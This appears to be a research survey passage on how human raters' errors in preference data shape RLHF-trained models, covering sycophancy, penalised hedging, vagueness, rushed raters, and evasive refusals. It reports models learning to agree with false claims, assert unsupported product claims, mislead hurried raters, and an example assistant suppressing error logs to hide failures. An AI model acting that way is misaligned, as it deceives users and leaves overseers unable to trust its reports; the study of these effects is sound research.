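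The gaps for different kinds of claims support this reading, up to a point. When users made well-supported factual claims, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Favoring agreement is unobjectionable in those cases. But in conversations about moral or interpersonal topics that included an invalid claim, the advantage was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters therefore favored agreement more strongly in these conversations than when users made well-supported factual claims.

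Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference between datasets may come partly from how raters understood their task. A Chatbot Arena voter may just choose the answer they like, while someone recruited to express their values may approach it differently. The datasets also contain different answers, and in Chatbot Arena a more agreeable answer may have won because it came from a better model.

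Community Alignment's raters in the United States still favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user's factual claim was invalid, though this figure rests on only 375 comparisons. Three of the study's authors helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap.

On 299 test answers, the grader agreed with the majority of three of the authors 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it reported inappropriate agreement where the majority saw none. The overall gaps were also positive in all three datasets when two other language models were used as graders. But the three graders often disagreed about individual answers, and they flagged between 31% and 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement. The direction of the overall gaps is therefore more trustworthy than the exact number of errors.

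Cheng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *ELEPHANT* with a different measure, "social sycophancy", which is the excessive validation of how a user wants to be seen. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, preferred answers showed significantly more of it than rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small.

### Contested claims and claims about values

The grader's label for a user's claim can largely stand in for an informed judge because it adds facts that the rater may have lacked when choosing. But to infer what this rater would choose with those facts, we also have to assume that someone who learns the claim is false would want the assistant to correct it.

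It is usually safe to assume that users want to hear about problems in their work. In one of the study's artificial test messages, a student has built a college application essay around an unsupported statistic about campus housing and mental health, and the application is due in three days. The student would surely rather hear about the problem now than after submitting it. The assumption is weaker for people who want only encouragement, like some raters of the founder's business plan.

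The seven labels differ in how much the facts can settle. The value-based example below is invented, and the others come from the study.

| Label | Example of a claim | What an informed rater would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The Earth orbits the Sun | The user is right |
| Partially valid | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet | The user is overstating something partly true |
| Invalid | The Great Wall of China is visible from space | The user is wrong |
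| Unsupported | Turmeric cures arthritis | The evidence doesn't back the user |
| Contested | Remote work is more productive | Experts disagree |
| Religious or value-based | Eating meat is wrong | Nothing that decides the question |
| Unverifiable | My boss yelled at me today | Nothing, unless the rater was there |

Under the informed standard, some votes on contested claims can still be errors. A manager who believes that research has proved remote work more productive might choose an answer that agrees, then prefer a balanced one after learning that the evidence is mixed. Another manager might already know about the disagreement and choose the same answer because they want help making the case for remote work. Only the first manager's vote is an error, but the two votes look the same in the data. So we can't say how much of the gap for contested moral or interpersonal claims consists of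 errors in Chatbot Arena (+19.6%), HH-RLHF (+14.7%) or Community Alignment (+3.3%).

Under the study's rules, answers to religious and value-based claims should be respectful and neither validate nor challenge the user. This rule is a decision about how AI assistants should behave, like those in OpenAI's Model Spec, and it may be a good one. A believer who prefers an answer that affirms their faith has not overlooked a fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method of scoring answers against a reference does not extend to questions of advice, taste or values for which no reference exists.

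The study's +23.4% figure for "invalid" and "moral or interpersonal" conversations is hard to interpret because it is unclear how a moral claim can be invalid. One explanation is that the team labeled each conversation by its least valid claim and allowed it to have several topics. A conversation about a quarrel could then fall into this group because the user also got a fact wrong. If so, part of the figure may reflect factual mistakes made during moral conversations.

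Other cases mix the two more closely. In one example the team used to test the grader, a landlord has ignored black mold for six months, and his tenant, the user, wants to destroy his ratings from several accounts. The model answer expresses sympathy but explains that this would mean posting fake reviews, and that one honest review would be more credible and less legally risky. The legal risk is a fact that could change the user's mind, but whether the landlord deserves fake reviews is a moral question. A user who understood the risk and still wanted support would have made no error under the informed standard. Calling that choice a mistake would require the reflective standard or somebody else's moral judgment.

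### How training enlarges a small preference

A net bias of 2 points might still produce a noticeably sycophantic model if training enlarges it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when training can do so. The paper considers prompts in which the user expresses a false belief and divides the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A *mixed pair* contains one of each. The reward model can learn directly whether agreement is better than correction only from choices in mixed pairs.

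For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The log-odds of that choice, ln(P / (1 − P)), are positive when P is above 50% and negative when it is below. The *tilt* of a prompt is the average of these log-odds over its mixed pairs, weighted by how often the model would write each answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the tilt equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting. A positive tilt means light training will make the model agree more.

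Because the tilt averages log-odds, it can differ in sign from the raters' overall preference. Suppose a model has one way of agreeing with a false claim and ten equally likely ways of correcting it. Raters prefer agreement to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer it to the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, only 1% of the time. Agreement gets 54% of the votes, but the tilt is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09. If informed raters would want the correction, most of the votes are errors, yet light training would make the model agree less because it would learn to write more corrections like the tenth.

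With heavier training, the average reward no longer settles the matter. Shapira and colleagues analyze an idealized form of RLHF in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β says how strongly training pursues reward instead of staying close to the original model. If the original model agrees with probability p, the trained model agrees with probability

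p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is its average over the correcting ones. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. At high β, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate m₁, so agreement can increase even if the average correction scores better.

In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one reward and every correction has another. Suppose the original model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correction choose the agreeing one 60% of the time. The reward gap is then ln(60/40), or 0.41, the same as in the founder's plan example, where praise won 60 of 100 votes. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β.

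| Training strength | Odds of agreement to correction | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.43 | 30% |
| β = 1 | 0.64 | 39% |
| β = 5 | 3.25 | 76.5% |

At β = 5, the model agrees with the user more often than the raters chose agreement. The raters favored agreement 60 to 40, but maximizing reward means producing whichever answer scores higher, and a strongly trained model does this most of the time.

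The calculation doesn't depend on the claim being false. If the claim were true and the original model and the raters behaved the same way, training would still raise agreement from 30% to 76.5%. We would call that a success, because the model would contradict a correct user 23.5% of the time instead of 70%. If informed raters always wanted the accurate answer, 60 of every 100 votes would be errors when the claim is false, and 40 when it is true. Because the votes and the training are the same in both cases, only the standard determines whether the shift is a failure or an improvement.

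Training can produce sycophancy even from votes that contain no errors. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and raters always choose agreement with true claims and correction of false ones. If the reward model can't distinguish true claims from false ones, it learns from agreement winning 80% of mixed pairs and scores agreement ln(80/20), or 1.39, higher than correction. A language model that originally agreed with 30% of false claims would agree with 63% of them after training at β = 1.

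Real reward models can recognize many false claims, so this is an extreme case. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility, that a reward model could learn a broader link between agreement and reward from a dataset with many valid claims. They recommend rebalancing preference data by the validity of users' claims before training. In the extreme case, equal numbers of true and false claims would remove the advantage of agreement, but the reward model would then also not favor agreeing with users who are right.

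Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with false claims. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its original level. In the worked case, it would be 0.41, equal to the reward gap, and the model would go back to agreeing 30% of the time. The penalty must not apply to true claims, so someone has to use the informed standard to identify the false claims in the prompts before developers can correct the training this way.

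They also measured how often reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and had a user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

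The researchers then drew several answers from another language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others, which supports their account of how optimization acts on a reward gap. But the 30–40% figure describes reward models, not the raters, whose choices the models may fit badly.

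### Raters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false claim. The answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows the claim is false. Or the rater may also believe the claim, and so think the answer is accurate.

The second reason should matter most when raters judge answers to their own prompts, since people who state a false belief usually hold it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the same people write the prompts and rate the answers.

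The Meta study provides only weak evidence. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and that dataset had the largest gap in conversations with an invalid claim and a moral or interpersonal topic. But when Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim and were open to criticism, the less agreeable answer had an advantage of 3.5 points, while in HH-RLHF the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 6.7 points. The datasets also differ in their topics, models and instructions. A better test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers. Sharma and colleagues expected independent raters to be more reliable than users who held a misconception, but their experiment didn't include such users for comparison.

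If the conjecture is right, a user's first vote would be especially poor evidence of the correct choice when the user is mistaken, even though the informed and reflective standards define that choice by the user's own values. This problem would affect votes from feedback buttons, including the thumbs votes that helped lead to the GPT-4o rollback, because the people who cast them are rating answers to their own messages.

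Developers could instead ask independent raters, who would be less likely to share the user's misconception but would have to guess whether the user wanted to be corrected. These raters might also bring in their own values, which is a serious drawback when the disagreement is partly moral.

Another option is to show users the evidence and ask them to choose again. Those who had believed the claim would probably switch, which would show that their first choice was an error. Others might still prefer the answer that agrees with them, and their votes would continue to make the model more sycophantic.

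## Raters' treatment of hedged, vague and evasive answers

Answer C told the founder that success depends on many factors. It didn't flatter her or agree with her, and it could hardly be wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether raters encourage such cautious, inoffensive answers. Raters for an early Anthropic assistant rewarded evasion, but in most later measurements, people or reward models gave lower scores to answers that sounded unsure.

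A *hedge* is wording that lowers or withholds commitment to a claim, whether or not the evidence justifies it. "It will probably rain" is a warranted hedge if the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, but not if the speaker can see that it is already raining. Few of the studies below checked whether the hedges their raters saw were warranted, so it is hard to tell how many of the raters' choices were errors.

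### Crowdworkers who rewarded evasion

Anthropic's early assistant, trained on crowdworkers' choices of helpful and harmless answers, often refused to discuss controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, traced this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests.

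The crowdworkers had followed Anthropic's instructions to choose the more harmless reply, and "I can't answer that" is about as harmless as a reply can be. For later tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Suppose a user wants help hacking into a neighbor's wifi. One reply is a bare refusal, and the other explains that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Choosing the bare refusal followed the first instructions but broke the later ones, so it became an error if raters stand in for the designers.

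When workers judged the older assistant by the new instructions, its harmlessness score fell during the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, because its reward model had learned from choices made under the old instructions. They then trained another assistant with harmlessness judgments from an AI model that followed written principles, and report that it was "virtually never evasive". They don't report how often the original workers chose evasive replies, so we don't know how large the workers' bias toward evasion was.

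### Confident answers in experiments from 2023 and 2024

When requests are harmless, raters seem to dislike evasion. For an experiment on now-obsolete models in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored their quality from 1 to 5, and another marked each text for ten kinds of error. The researchers estimated that, of the ten, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

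In a second experiment, they used hidden instructions to vary how confident the answers sounded. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, Llama 2 13B generated a warning that the drink was dangerous and a recommendation to consult a licensed distiller. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness correlated with quality scores (0.68), and the cautious answers scored worst.

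These scores don't show that the raters made mistakes. The models had to sound unsure however reliable their answers were, so many of their hedges didn't reflect real uncertainty, and an informed rater might also have given the hedged answers lower scores. Hosking and colleagues also point out that good answers may seem more assertive to people.

The crowdworkers' judgments of factual errors are better evidence. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error, leaving out refusals, and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones. The researchers found fewer in cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Under the informed standard, a rater who chooses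 an answer because its confidence hides a mistake has usually made an error. The researchers were not neutral judges, though, and they put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own labels.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against uncertainty in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, so raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained them. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%). The raters apparently liked plain statements and did not particularly favor expressions of certainty.

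A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of uncertainty. The 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain wording means the plain version would win 99.7% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. This probably overstates the effect on real answers, because the test paired questions about capital cities with short openings such as "I think it's".

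The raters may also have had good reason to reject some of the hedged texts. Zhou and colleagues gave nine language models multiple-choice questions, often prompting them to state their confidence. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed uncertainty. If hedged answers in the preference datasets were also less likely to be right, raters who cared only about accuracy, and could recognize it, would have rejected them more often than confident ones.

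Another of their experiments shows that hedges help readers decide when to rely on an AI. Participants saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of answers from an AI called Marvin, then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was uncertain. In a scored version of 50 rounds, where Marvin hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. When Marvin was confidently wrong in five of the first 20 rounds, they averaged only 86% in the later rounds, even though its wording was reliable again. Raters comparing two answers don't usually have to decide whether to look anything up, so they may undervalue a hedge that would help with that decision.

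### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models still penalize uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the reward model from Zhou's study and four newer ones on questions with known answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers without changing the content, so the hedged answers were no worse than the plain ones. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

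The researchers then found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from flat ones. Removing it significantly reduced the bias. Each corrected model ranked flat answers higher on questions where it had originally ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it had not. The models therefore seem to have contained some information about which answers deserved a hedge, which their general bias against uncertainty had obscured.

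Vagueness is a different fault from hedging, since an answer can make many broad claims without sounding unsure of any of them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared how people and four reward models judged vague answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers of about the same length, one that touched on many points and one that went into detail on a single point. Three of the study's authors judged each pair, and their majority verdict served as the human judgment. The reward models picked the vague answer about 61% of the time, well above the human rate, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, which is worse than expected from random choice.

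Most of this preference for vague answers probably came from the reward models rather than their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, the correlation between vagueness and the recorded choices was about the same as in the authors' judgments. When the researchers trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected answer had been made vague, the models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human majority fell by about 23 points.

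The vagueness test used expert judges, so it doesn't show whether ordinary raters have the same preferences. It also used scientific questions, chosen because they call for detailed answers. Someone with an everyday question might reasonably prefer a broad overview.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training for immediate user satisfaction increased "weasel words" by 26.8% in a simulated shop. They define these as vague qualifiers that dodge firm statements, such as a claim that a product "may" help in "some" cases. A language model identified the qualifiers without checking whether the evidence justified them, so the increase could include warranted hedges. People also struggled to apply the study's categories consistently, with agreement between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

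Another part of the study does separate the two kinds of hedge. The researchers controlled whether the assistant had information that a product included the feature a customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They then recorded what the assistant told the customer. The figures below are for Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024.

| What the assistant knew | What it told the customer | Before training | After training |
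|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the feature | Uncertain (a warranted hedge) | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Nothing about the feature | The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | Uncertain (an empty hedge) | 26.3% | 6.3% |
| The product lacks the feature | The product has it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training reduced both kinds of hedge, and in most cases the assistant instead gave the customer good news that was unsupported or false. It may have used more vague qualifiers in doing so, since "this phone may offer excellent 5G in some areas" still conveys that the phone supports 5G. These results come from training one model for satisfaction, so we can't infer from them how often people would choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one.

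### Judging a hedge by the evidence or by the truth

Under the informed standard, the rater has "the relevant facts", but it is unclear whether these include the truth of an uncertain claim. An *evidence-relative* judge knows everything that could reasonably have been known when the assistant answered. A *truth-relative* judge also knows whether the claim was true. The two agree about whether the Great Wall is visible from space, because the available evidence settles the question. They can disagree about forecasts and other claims that the available evidence leaves open.

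Researchers use both kinds of judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) asked people which of two assistants better conveyed its own certainty, and told them to ignore whether the answers were correct. This is close to the evidence-relative reading, but the evidence is the model's own, so a model that was sincerely certain of something absurd could do well.

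By contrast, the scoring guide in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with correctness. It gives a confident, entirely wrong answer 1 out of 5, an unconfident wrong answer 2 and "I don't know" 3. Fein and colleagues also base their ideal ranking on correctness, placing an unhedged correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer.

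The truth-relative reading is appealing because hedging only wrong claims can help people reject them, but this requires knowing which claims are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew which of an AI partner's contributions were wrong hedged all of those and none of the correct ones. People's acceptance of wrong contributions fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on correct ones. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged contributions were correct, and the hedges had no statistically significant effect on acceptance.

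### How knowing the truth can favor overconfidence

This matters for training. Suppose the founder asks whether her courier will raise its prices before Christmas. It has done so in eight of the last ten years and we have no other evidence, so we can put the probability at 80%. One answer says flatly that prices will rise, and another gives an 80% chance.

The *Brier loss* of a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower loss means the forecast was closer to what happened. For comparison, suppose the founder reads an empty hedge or a refusal as a 50% forecast.

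| Answer | Probability conveyed | Loss if prices rise | Loss if they don't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prices will rise" | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "There's an 80% chance" | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| "They may or may not rise", or a refusal | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The expected loss of the 80% answer is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. An evidence-relative judge who wants the most accurate forecast therefore always prefers it. A truth-relative judge chooses whichever answer came closer once the outcome is known. If prices rise, the flat answer has a loss of 0 and the 80% answer has a loss of 0.04, so this judge prefers the flat answer. Over many questions like this, that happens in 80% of pairs.

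Suppose a reward model is trained on these verdicts and can't predict which of the 80%-likely claims are true. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the flat answer a lead of ln(80/20) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The reward model therefore favors the answer with the higher expected loss, even though every verdict was correct by the truth-relative standard. If the language model originally gave each answer half the time, the idealized training described by Shapira and colleagues would multiply the odds of the flat answer by 4^β. The language model would then assert 80% of these claims flatly at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 5.

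The votes show which answer won but not by how much. In five typical cases, the flat answer wins four times by 0.04 and loses once by 0.36, so the hedged answer's average Brier loss is lower by 0.04.

Fein's ranking leaves the same question open because it gives the order of the rewards but not the distances between them. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, hedging it gets a higher average reward than stating it flatly only if a wrong flat statement lowers the reward, relative to hedging, by more than four times as much as a right one raises it.

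The reward for overconfidence is largest for highly likely claims, where overconfidence does the least harm. If a claim is 95% likely, the learned reward gap is ln 19, or about 2.94, but the flat answer's expected loss is only 0.0025 higher than that of an accurate hedge. At 55%, the gap is only 0.20, while the flat answer's expected loss is about 0.20 higher. Light training therefore does limited damage, but strong training can still remove the hedges from claims barely more likely than not, because even a small gap is enough.

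The choice of judge can also change which rater makes more errors. A rater who always picks the 80% answer over the flat one makes no errors under the evidence-relative standard but errs in 80% of pairs under the truth-relative one. A rater who always picks the flat answer errs in every pair under the evidence-relative standard and in 20% of pairs under the truth-relative one.

### Warranted hedges, empty hedges and refusals

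In each comparison in the table, the rater rejects the warranted hedge, "There's an 80% chance", in favor of one of the other answers. The two informed judges assume that the rater wants an accurate forecast.

| Standard | Picks "Prices will rise" | Picks "They may or may not rise" | Picks a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective | An error if, after thought, they would want the odds | Usually an error | An error unless they would still want no forecast |
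| Informed, evidence-relative | An error | An error | An error |
| Informed, truth-relative | An error in 20% of cases | An error in 80% of cases | An error in 80% of cases |
| Expert | Probably an error | An error | Probably an error |
| Long-run | Depends on what the founder did with the answer | Depends on what she did | Depends on what she did |

Reflection helps raters spot an empty hedge more than it helps them check a warranted one. Anyone who thinks about "They may or may not rise" will notice that it gives no information, but checking the 80% figure requires the courier's past prices.

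Some raters might want a firm answer even after thinking about it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) treats wanting to hear about uncertainty as a personal preference, and predicts that people with a strong need for definite answers will want an assistant to hide it. It cites a science-news experiment by Ratcliff and Wicke in which disclosing uncertainty had no overall effect. If a founder knows that the chance is 80% and still prefers to hear a plain "yes", her choice is not an error under either the reflective or the evidence-relative standard. The assistant may still have a duty to give her the odds.

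An expert in freight prices would probably give the odds and dislike an empty hedge. The expert might accept a flat "yes" if the person asking only needs to set a budget, since an 80% chance of a rise is enough reason to plan for one. A refusal would be harder to defend, because the courier's past prices are useful and harmless to share.

The long-run verdict depends on more than the forecast's accuracy. If the flat answer led the founder to raise her own prices in time, she may be glad it left no room for doubt. If prices didn't rise as forecast and she lost customers, she will probably wish it had mentioned the 20% chance of that. A refusal might even have served her best, if it led her to phone the courier and get a fixed price. People who get many forecasts from the same assistant have a better reason to value warranted hedges, because they can learn what its wording means, as Marvin's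 users did.

Refusing a harmful request differs from forecasting because accuracy is not at issue. In the wifi example, the bare refusal and the explanation protect the neighbor equally well. More facts would not show the raters that one reply is safer, and after reflection some might prefer the short refusal and others the explanation. None of the four standards clearly makes the crowdworkers' choice of evasive replies an error. It became an error under Anthropic's later instructions, which asked for an assistant that explains its objections.

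## Raters who lacked the time to check answers and code

The crowdworkers' choice of evasive replies was hard to call a mistake because no fact settled which reply was better. But a program either solves the problem or doesn't, so a rater who wants a working program but approves a broken one has made a mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often hurried raters made this mistake before and after a model went through RLHF.

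### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the reading task, raters saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading the passage alone would take about fifteen minutes at 250 words a minute. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could write and run their own tests.

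The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They paid more for correct judgments than for wrong ones. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the right answers to the reading questions. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with its problem, an average of 34 tests per problem.

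The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder, each with seven billion parameters and both long obsolete. The researchers trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for this task and once with one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

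| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so it compares raters' reactions to two wrong outputs for the same question. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance.

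Raters were as careful after the model was trained as before. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors with the trained model, so the result didn't come from a few gullible raters. Some wrong approvals of programs were probably guesses, because raters who claimed to be 75% sure never earned less than those who said they had no idea. But the pay was the same for both versions, so it doesn't explain the rise in errors.

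### The dispute over the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading experiments. During training, the language model received only the opening of each story, and GPT-4o classified 86–88% of these openings as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only favor arguments that sounded right.

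They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, supplying the full stories and replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains much of the original result, but the choice of model or the other changes in their setup must also have mattered.

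Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain with the task-specific reward model. They found a milder version of the issue in the programming task, where training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They say they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cutoff accounted for most of the effect there.

The original researchers reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say that many developers cut long texts in training, and that they themselves withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check a long document. The second point is not very convincing. Before RLHF, raters with three minutes and the full passage rejected more than half of the wrong answers, so they were evidently checking something, whereas a reward model without the passage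 has nothing to check answers against.

The reading experiments are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people, but better evidence about raters, who did have the passage. Raters with three minutes accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong arguments, whatever made those arguments persuasive. Even before RLHF, raters accepted between 30% and 47% of wrong outputs across the two tasks.

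### Why these approvals count as errors

An approval here, like a thumbs-up, is an error if the standard's judge would have rejected the output. The founder's admirers may have wanted praise more than accuracy, but Wen and colleagues asked their raters for correct answers and paid extra for them. Showing one of these raters the sentence in the story that contradicts an answer would change the rater's verdict but not the rater's values.

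In the reading task, the people who set the reference answers were actual informed judges, with the same kind of material as the raters but no time limit. The reflective standard gives the same verdict as the informed one, because the raters already had the passage and careful thought would include reading it. An expert reader would agree, and so would anyone who later relied on the answer and found it was wrong. The evidence-relative and truth-relative versions of the informed standard also agree, since the passage is enough to determine the correct answer.

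The programming case is nearly as clear. A program that fails a valid test is broken, whatever anyone thinks of it. But the researchers never gave the same raters more time, and some of the students may have lacked the skill to find the fault even in a week.

### Missing time, missing skill and missing access

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish people who can't see everything an AI system did from people who can see it but lack the competence to judge it. For example, someone may have every line of an attempted proof and still not know whether the proof is correct. Both problems differ from a shortage of time.

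| What the rater lacks | Example | What would correct the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three minutes for a fifteen-minute passage | The same rater with longer to check |
| Skill | A complete proof that the rater can't follow | Training, or a mathematician's judgment |
| Access | A record of the system's work with a failure missing | Evidence of what the system actually did |

Raters usually miss fabricated citations because they lack time. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which draws on Wen's study, points out that only checking can distinguish an answer that has sources from one that appears to, and that developers skip this expensive step when they collect preferences. Most raters could look up a reference if paid to. A rater who finds the reference but can't tell whether it supports the claim lacks skill, and one who can't see it because it is confidential lacks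 access.

We can tell whether a rater lacked time, skill or information by changing one of them at a time. If a rater reverses a choice after an extra hour with the same material, the problem was time. If the rater keeps the choice but a specialist chooses differently, the problem was probably skill. Developers can pay for more time and make up for missing skill with specialist raters or AI assistance, but a record that leaves out what happened may mislead a specialist as badly as anyone else.

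### A failure missing from the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when raters judge a system by observations that don't show everything it did. In its simplest example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software and the rater reads a log of its work. In one run, the second installation fails and the log shows an error. In the other, it also fails, but the assistant has suppressed the error message, so the log doesn't mention the second installation and the rater can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried it.

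Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rater values no attempt at 0, a visible failure at −2 and a hidden failure at −5, which is lower because nobody will know to repair it. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure, they value that log at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. That is higher than −2, so the rater picks the hidden failure, which is actually 3 points worse, and would still pick it after studying the two logs for a month.

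The choice is an error under the informed standard, because the rater would reverse it on learning about the hidden failure, but not under the reflective standard, because the rater reasoned sensibly from the available facts. A more suspicious rater would do better on this pair but worse on others. A rater who thinks that silent logs hide failures more than 40% of the time will prefer a visible failure to a silent log, and will therefore also reject the work of an assistant that really did leave the system alone.

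Lang and colleagues consider settings in which the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that if training on raters' choices favors a system that is worse than the best one available by the raters' own values, it must differ from the best system in at least one of two ways. Either it makes raters overestimate its work more and looks better to them, or it sacrifices real performance to stop them from underestimating its work. Lang and colleagues illustrate the second with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

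Collecting more choices may not solve the problem, even if developers know exactly how raters interpret each log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned off error messages. Even unlimited comparisons between logs therefore can't show how much raters would mind the assistant turning off the messages when the installation happens to succeed. Raters may have a definite view on this, and it would count under the informed standard.

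The proofs assume that raters calculate expected values from their beliefs, with some random variation in their choices. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't do this, but they expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

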